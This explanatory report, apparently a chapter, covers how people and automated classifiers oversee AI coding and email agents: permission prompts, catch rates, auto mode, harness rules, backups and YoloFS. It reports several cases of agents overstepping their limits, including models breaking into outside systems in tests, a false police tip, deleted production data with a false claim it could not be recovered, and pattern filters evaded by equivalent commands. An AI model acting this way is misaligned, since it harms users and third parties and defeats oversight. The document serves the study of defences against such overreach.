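People's own accounts are a little more favorable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer interviewed for the study complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

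*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a much smaller group of 16 people. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

### What the catch rates do to the rule for asking

The rule for asking compares the loss prevented, p × d × L, with the burden of the interruption. The earlier examples used a guess for d, the chance that the user notices a problem, but Anthropic's study provides some measured values.

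The table applies them to the customer table, where the expected loss is $50, and to the one-line email that might make a costly promise, where it is $5. An interruption still costs 50 cents.

| Reviewer | Chance of catching a bad action (d) | Loss prevented, customer table | Loss prevented, email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who always notices | 100% | $50.00 | $5.00 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $8.50 | $0.85 |
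| All testers | 13.6% | $6.80 | $0.68 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Auto mode | 89% | $44.50 | $4.45 |

Asking about the customer table is worthwhile in every row, though with the average tester it only reduces the expected loss from $50 to $43.20. Asking about the email is worth slightly more than the interruption early in the day, but after 50 prompts it is worth half as much, so it is no longer worth the interruption.

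Asking a person is even harder to justify if an automatic check has already allowed the action. Auto mode would leave $5.50 of the expected loss on the customer table. People caught six of the 116 planted commands that it allowed, or about 5 percent. At that rate, asking them as well would prevent about 28 cents of loss and cost 50 cents in interruption. It would be worthwhile only if the person caught at least one in eleven of the bad actions that auto mode allowed.

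Six shell commands are little evidence to base a policy on, and the shop owner might well be better at noticing a refund they never meant to offer. But the calculation shows that adding a person to an automatic check doesn't necessarily make it much safer.

### How far to trust the 13.6 percent

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. In that article, it also advertises that auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption. Anthropic chose the commands, the wording of the prompts and the comparison, though none of this makes the figures wrong. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation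 of Anthropic's security claims.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is a sensible policy, and a tester who approved a destructive command in somebody else's test environment may have been following it. Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that people adjust their oversight to what they think is at stake, so a light review doesn't always mean blind trust.

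There are also reasons to think real users would do worse than the testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and each met a dangerous command within one session, whereas a programmer may go weeks without seeing one. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. The request that erased PocketOS's data would have been harder to judge, because a person who saw "delete this volume" would have needed to know what was on it.

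An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome and most of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68 percent.

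Yan's participants had no money or data at stake either, so the lack of stakes can't fully explain Anthropic's 13.6 percent catch rate. Other differences could matter more. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and well over a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The experiments don't show how much each of these contributed. The 13.6 percent figure is best treated as a result for one kind of prompt in one setting, not as the general rate at which people notice bad actions.

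Still, 35 percent of that group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

### Older warnings and confident advisers

Security researchers had seen much of this before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of the older studies. Few Android users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, and few understood them. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog out of habit if it looks like ones they already know. People also pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. But a large 2013 study of browser warnings found that their effect depended strongly on their design.

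Automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system when one's own judgement or other evidence should count for more, can also lead people to approve a bad action. Users have usually chosen an agent because it is good at the job, so they may trust the step it proposes. A browser warning is meant to discourage the user from continuing, whereas a permission prompt appears when the agent has already selected the next step and needs only a click to proceed.

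*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested how far experts follow such an assistant. Fifty practitioners analysed data with an AI coding agent and had to make several decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but the participants didn't know this. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

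The trial shows that people can feel they have made a decision that the agent largely made for them. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The trial doesn't show that experts would approve something harmful, because both options were defensible and following the agent was not a mistake.

### Real sessions that Anthropic had flagged

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

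Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

These sessions involved real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the safety systems may not flag both kinds equally. In a hypothetical example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of them serious cases. If the systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the serious cases, then serious cases make up 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes are equally safe.

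Users also chose their own mode at the time, so those who opted into auto mode may have had different tasks or kept better backups. And since half the command-line users had rules that let some commands run automatically, a session with manual approval could include a harmful action that the user was never asked to approve. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence than the gap between 6.3 and 2.4 suggests.

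### A model in place of the user

Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to the second model. That model sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. The reviewer checks whether the action is on a list of dangerous types, such as mass deletion or sending private data elsewhere, and whether the user authorised it. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one blocked.

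If an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

This spares users many interruptions. In Anthropic's March tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overreach. These cases are a harder test than planted commands because the agent had attempted them while trying to help. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and its August article still recommends that users review important changes to production systems themselves. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

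Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). In late October Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps too, so the change reaches people who have never written a shell command. The evidence Anthropic published in August covered only Claude Code, and an automatic check that is good at detecting destructive commands may be worse at detecting an email the sender will regret.

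### An empty ritual, or a badly designed question?

Some people conclude that permission prompts are a formality. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* takes the 93 percent approval rate as an admission that human review isn't working as designed, and asks what happens when everyone stops pretending that it is. This view has considerable merit, because a prompt that nobody reads makes the user feel in control and lets the company say afterwards that the user approved the action. Participants in Yan's study reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that gave the weakest protection.

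People also can't solve the problem by deciding to read more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

The opposing view is that people miss bad actions because approval prompts are badly designed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of approval systems, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues listed uninformative prompts as a cause of 31 of their 290 reports. One prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains, so someone could read the prompt carefully and still learn almost nothing about whether to approve it.

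On this view, companies should ask for approval less often and explain more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for asking less often by comparing a guard that interrupts the user five times with one that interrupts hundreds of times and wears the user out before the dangerous request arrives.

Hossain and colleagues tested approval prompts with better explanations. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to object. Eighty volunteers each used one of four prompt designs to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

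| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

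The last design showed reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts at all. The further gain from arranging them better could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each design.

Better prompts take longer, but they seem worth the extra time for serious actions. The last design takes 17 seconds longer than the first, which costs about 28 cents if a user's time is worth $60 an hour. If the same catch rates applied to the customer table, the last design would prevent another $15.40 of expected loss. Few users would want to spend 33 seconds on each of a hundred prompts a day, so clearer prompts also need to appear less often.

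Asking people for approval less often is probably not enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled the routine actions, so people made ten decisions instead of 18, and those ten included every overreaching action. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who reviewed all 18, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

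People also find it hard to reduce the number of questions they are asked. Yan let a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an action that overreached, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the assistant is waiting for an answer, even though it feels cautious.

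The evidence fits the second view better than the first. People caught 13.6 percent of bad actions in one study, about 60 percent in another and 76 percent with the best prompts in a third, which is too wide a range if approval never works. But the higher rates come from short experiments full of bad requests. None of these studies tested whether clear prompts still work after months in which nearly every request has been fine, as will be the case for most users.

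Some companies already divide the work this way, keeping human review for the actions that are hardest to take back. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each comment that Claude writes on a colleague's work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto still approves each action by hand when Claude is working on production systems. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, so their examples provide little evidence of how safe it is.

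A useful prompt would show the shop owner that the email promises a full refund by Friday and that the parcel arrived on time. "Allow send_email?" leaves the owner to find that out. Alexa's last question in Portland was just as uninformative. It asked only whether a name was right, and didn't mention that a recording of the couple's conversation was about to be sent outside the house. A fuller question might have caught their attention. If they still hadn't heard it, the Echo should have required a much clearer yes than one word taken from a conversation about floors.

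## What limits the harm when nobody is asked?

An assistant that sends email without asking will sometimes send the wrong one, but its owner can still limit the harm from its mistakes. Software can block the assistant's access to things it doesn't need and save the old version of whatever it changes. These measures work even if nobody reads a prompt at the right moment, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

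### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the harness

The shop requires a manager to approve any refund above $50. The owner can write this rule in the assistant's instructions or have a developer program the refund tool to reject larger amounts. On most days, the owner would see no difference between the two.

The written rule works only if the model still has it, understands it and follows it. Zhong and colleagues point out in their study of 290 reports that a better model would solve only part of this problem. If context compaction has removed an instruction, even an obedient model can't follow it. The programmed rule is code that runs after the model produces its tool call, so it blocks an $80 refund whether the model lost the written rule, misread it or found a reason to ignore it.

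But code enforces only the rules its author wrote. The assistant could still split an $80 refund in two to get around a limit on single refunds, unless the tool also limited the total one customer can receive in a week.

Coding agents have the same problem with many more commands. Harnesses often compare a command with a list of patterns before running it. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such a filter failed because it checked the command's wording and not its effect. For example, a filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, won't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues argue for attaching the rule to the file, so it applies to every program that touches the file.

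No simple program can check rules such as "don't promise anything we wouldn't honour", so the owner still has to write them in the prompt. A second model can look for violations, and the harness can act on the result. Anthropic has built a check of this kind for its own tests. When a classifier flags unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape the test environment, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The model under test can't override the block, but the software only blocks an action if the classifier flags it.

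### Why Anthropic disconnected its tests

Four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after they had been wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access. That statement did not block their connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe.

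*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026, when it disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police and several other unintended actions. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic said it did so because its alignment training, meant to make models behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. It will keep the evaluations offline until it is confident it can monitor and control its agents.

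This seems the right response while the company can't yet rely on the model's training. A model can't send a tip to a police website it can't reach, however it interprets its task. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute has made a similar change and no longer includes internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

The cut-off applies only to evaluations, though, and Anthropic found the unintended actions in its staff's own use of Claude as well. The model that obtained Georgia's election data without paying was helping a researcher with a project, so a similar case could happen again. Customers' agents also still use the live web. Anthropic may also learn less about how its models behave on real websites by testing them on copies, especially if the models can detect that a site is a copy.

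### Permissions, spending caps and stop controls

Few users can disconnect an assistant completely, because it needs some access to be useful. They can give it less.

A narrow permission covers only what the task requires. If Jer Crane's token at PocketOS had covered only web addresses, Railway would have rejected the agent's request to delete his data. Expiry dates limit the harm from forgotten tokens, because an agent that finds an expired token in an old file can't use it.

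Narrowing permissions and limiting how long they last don't help much when the task itself needs a dangerous permission. An agent that tidies a mailbox has to be able to move mail, and an hour is long enough to move all of it. Narrow permissions also take more effort to set up, so people in a hurry tend to grant broad ones.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can spend by mistake. If Geoffrey Fowler had given Operator a card with a $20 limit, the card company would have refused the $31.43 charge for eggs. The cap has to apply to the total, or an agent could place ten orders of $20 each. A cap wouldn't have helped the family in Wagman's example, whose agent stayed within budget but booked the wrong weekend.

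If something goes wrong, the user needs to be able to stop the agent remotely. The messages Summer Yue sent from her phone were only more text for the model. A real stop control sends a signal to the harness, which kills the running command and blocks further calls. If the agent works through an online account, the user can often get a similar result from any device by revoking the agent's access to that account.

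A stop button on Yue's phone could have saved much of her email, but it would not have helped Crane, whose data was gone in nine seconds. Stopping an agent halfway can also cause problems, for instance if it has moved only half the records in a database.

### What Replit changed

Fortune reported that within days of the deletion of Jason Lemkin's live data, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and plans for a mode in which users could discuss a project without the agent changing it. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation began as a beta. Plushcap, which summarises company blogs, adds that Replit made its agent better at consulting the documentation before answering. This change addresses the false statement that Lemkin's data could not be recovered.

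The separation between the development and production databases matters most. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can't modify the production database. It experiments on a development database, and when it needs live data, it reads from a copy it can't change. Users no longer have to rely on a written code freeze, as Lemkin did.

Changes to the development database can still affect live data. When the user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database to the production one. If the agent has removed a column from the development database, publishing can remove the real column and its data. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of the live system, and waits for approval. It also drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms the rename. The last protection is therefore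 a confirmation step, which users may click through as they do with others.

Once the user publishes the agent's code, it can also damage live data, because the finished app must be able to write to its own database. The ban on changes covers the database that Replit manages, but some apps use an outside database through a password stored in the project. Their owners should check what the agent could do with that password.

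Replit's *Data recovery* describes restoring the production database to an earlier moment after damage occurs. On the Core plan the history goes back seven days, so a fault that somebody notices on the eighth day may be too old to undo this way. Replit also warns that restoring the database doesn't restore the app's code, so a user could recover the data and leave the faulty code running.

In September 2025, two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) added a setting for how independently the agent works, from "Low", where it only carries out a list of tasks, to "Max", where its planning is completely autonomous. Even a more independent agent can do less damage to the live records once it can't access them, so offering this setting so soon after an agent had acted against its user's instructions is less strange than it may look.

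### Where to keep the backup

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it too. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway kept the disaster backups somewhere else.

Programmers often make the same mistake with git, which records earlier versions of their code. Zhong and colleagues point out that git stores this history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where an agent can overwrite or delete it. Git also doesn't record files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive.

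Coding agents' own undo functions also had gaps. An earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues compared six products. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could reverse changes made with their built-in editing tools but not those made with shell commands, and Codex had no rollback of its own. Matt Shumer lost his files to a shell command in Codex.

### A file system that keeps the old version

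Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS to solve this. It is a file system, the part of a computer's software that stores and retrieves files, and it sits between the agent and the disk.

When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own version and can keep working as if the change were real. At the end, the user gets a list of every file the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user can then accept or discard the changes, but the agent can't accept them itself.

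YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command did. An agent that sees an unexpected deletion can go back to the previous snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can't hide a mistake by going back.

Reading a file needs different treatment because nobody can undo it. If a program the agent runs tries to open the user's private login key, YoloFS pauses the program and prompts the user to allow or deny access to that file. The user can answer just for that request or set a rule for future ones. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

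Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects and gave the same tasks to agents working without it. One command was supposed to check code for errors but deleted source files.

| Agent | Damaged the files | Asked the user | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 | 1 | |
| Copilot | 10 | 1 | |
| Gemini | 9 | 0 | Command failed to run in 2 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | Agent reversed the damage in 8; user could still reject it in 3 |

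When Codex asked the user for approval, it named only the command, which sounded harmless. A user who said yes would have lost the files, so Codex is less safe than it looks in this table.

In one of the three cases that Claude Code didn't reverse, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and Claude took this for a normal part of releasing software. The files in all three cases were recoverable, but only if the user spotted the problem in the final list. The researchers didn't test whether users would. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list would have been short, whereas a real session might change hundreds of files.

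A second experiment measured how often the system interrupted people. It used 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved how often Claude Code interrupted the user, without making the agent less successful. Most of the gain came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS never prompted the user and Claude Code without YoloFS did so 0.8 times per task. Codex did just as well on this measure but didn't offer the same way to undo a mistake.

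The designers ran these tests on their own system, and each routine task had only one step. Still, the basic idea is sound. If a person can easily reverse a change, the agent has less need to ask about it first, which answers much of the complaint about tedious prompts. The main limit is that YoloFS covers only files on one computer, so it can't restore a database that an agent has deleted on a hosting company's server or recall a sent email.

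### Holding an email for ten minutes

Any safeguard for email has to work before the message is sent. A delay is a weaker safeguard than a draft, because the mail software sends a delayed message after a fixed time unless somebody cancels it.

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 1,000 emails a month, all while the owner is at work (the numbers here are invented). Twenty of its replies contain a serious mistake. One hundred replies go to addresses the shop has never written to before. Some of these were meant for somebody else, so this group contains eight of the 20 mistakes.

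The owner could let all 1,000 emails go out immediately, hold each one for ten minutes, or hold only the 100 addressed to new recipients. An owner who has to check all 1,000 glances at each for five seconds and notices a quarter of the mistakes, while one who checks only the 100 spends 15 seconds on each and notices half of the mistakes in them.

| | Send at once | Hold everything | Hold new recipients only |
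|---|---|---|---|
| Emails held | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mistakes stopped, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistakes sent | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Owner's checking time | None | 83 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total delay for recipients | None | 167 hours | 17 hours |

Holding only the emails to new recipients stops almost as many mistakes as holding every email, with less than a third of the owner's time and a tenth of the delay. This is true only if mistakes are concentrated in those emails. If they were no more likely than the rest to contain mistakes, they would contain two of the 20 mistakes, and the hold would stop one.

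A hold on emails to new recipients would also miss the email that promised a full refund by Friday, because the shop had written to that customer before. The shop's owner might do better to hold any email that mentions a refund. A hold for new recipients suits an agent that might write to strangers, such as the one that thanked Rob Pike. Someone who opened the outbox would be likely to notice three hundred unsolicited emails waiting there.

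A delay helps only if someone checks the emails before it ends. If the assistant also answered email at night, the ten-minute hold would expire while the owner slept and would stop nothing. Drafts avoid this problem because they aren't sent until the owner reviews them. If the assistant wrote only drafts, and the owner spent 15 seconds on each and noticed half the mistakes, the owner would stop ten of them. But this would take more than four hours a month, and customers would have to wait until the owner got to their email.

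### What nobody can roll back

All these measures help less once an action has changed what someone knows or believes, or once someone else controls the result. Taking down the article about Scott Shambaugh would not have made its readers forget it.

A leaked secret is sometimes easier to deal with because it can be replaced. If an agent exposes a password, its owner can change it so that the old one stops working, as Replit tells users to do when a database's connection details have leaked. Anyone who used the old password in the meantime still keeps what they took. A leaked medical record or private letter can't be invalidated this way. This is why YoloFS, which lets agents change files freely, still prompts the user before they read sensitive ones.

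A false report can cause harm through people who act on it in good faith. If detectives had questioned someone because of Claude Haiku 4.5's tip, a later correction could not have undone the questioning.

The only full remedy for actions like these is to have someone review them beforehand, unless the agent can do without the ability to take them. Review works only if the reviewer notices the problem. That would have been easy in Philadelphia, since anyone at Anthropic who read the tip before it was sent would have known that the model had no information about the murder.
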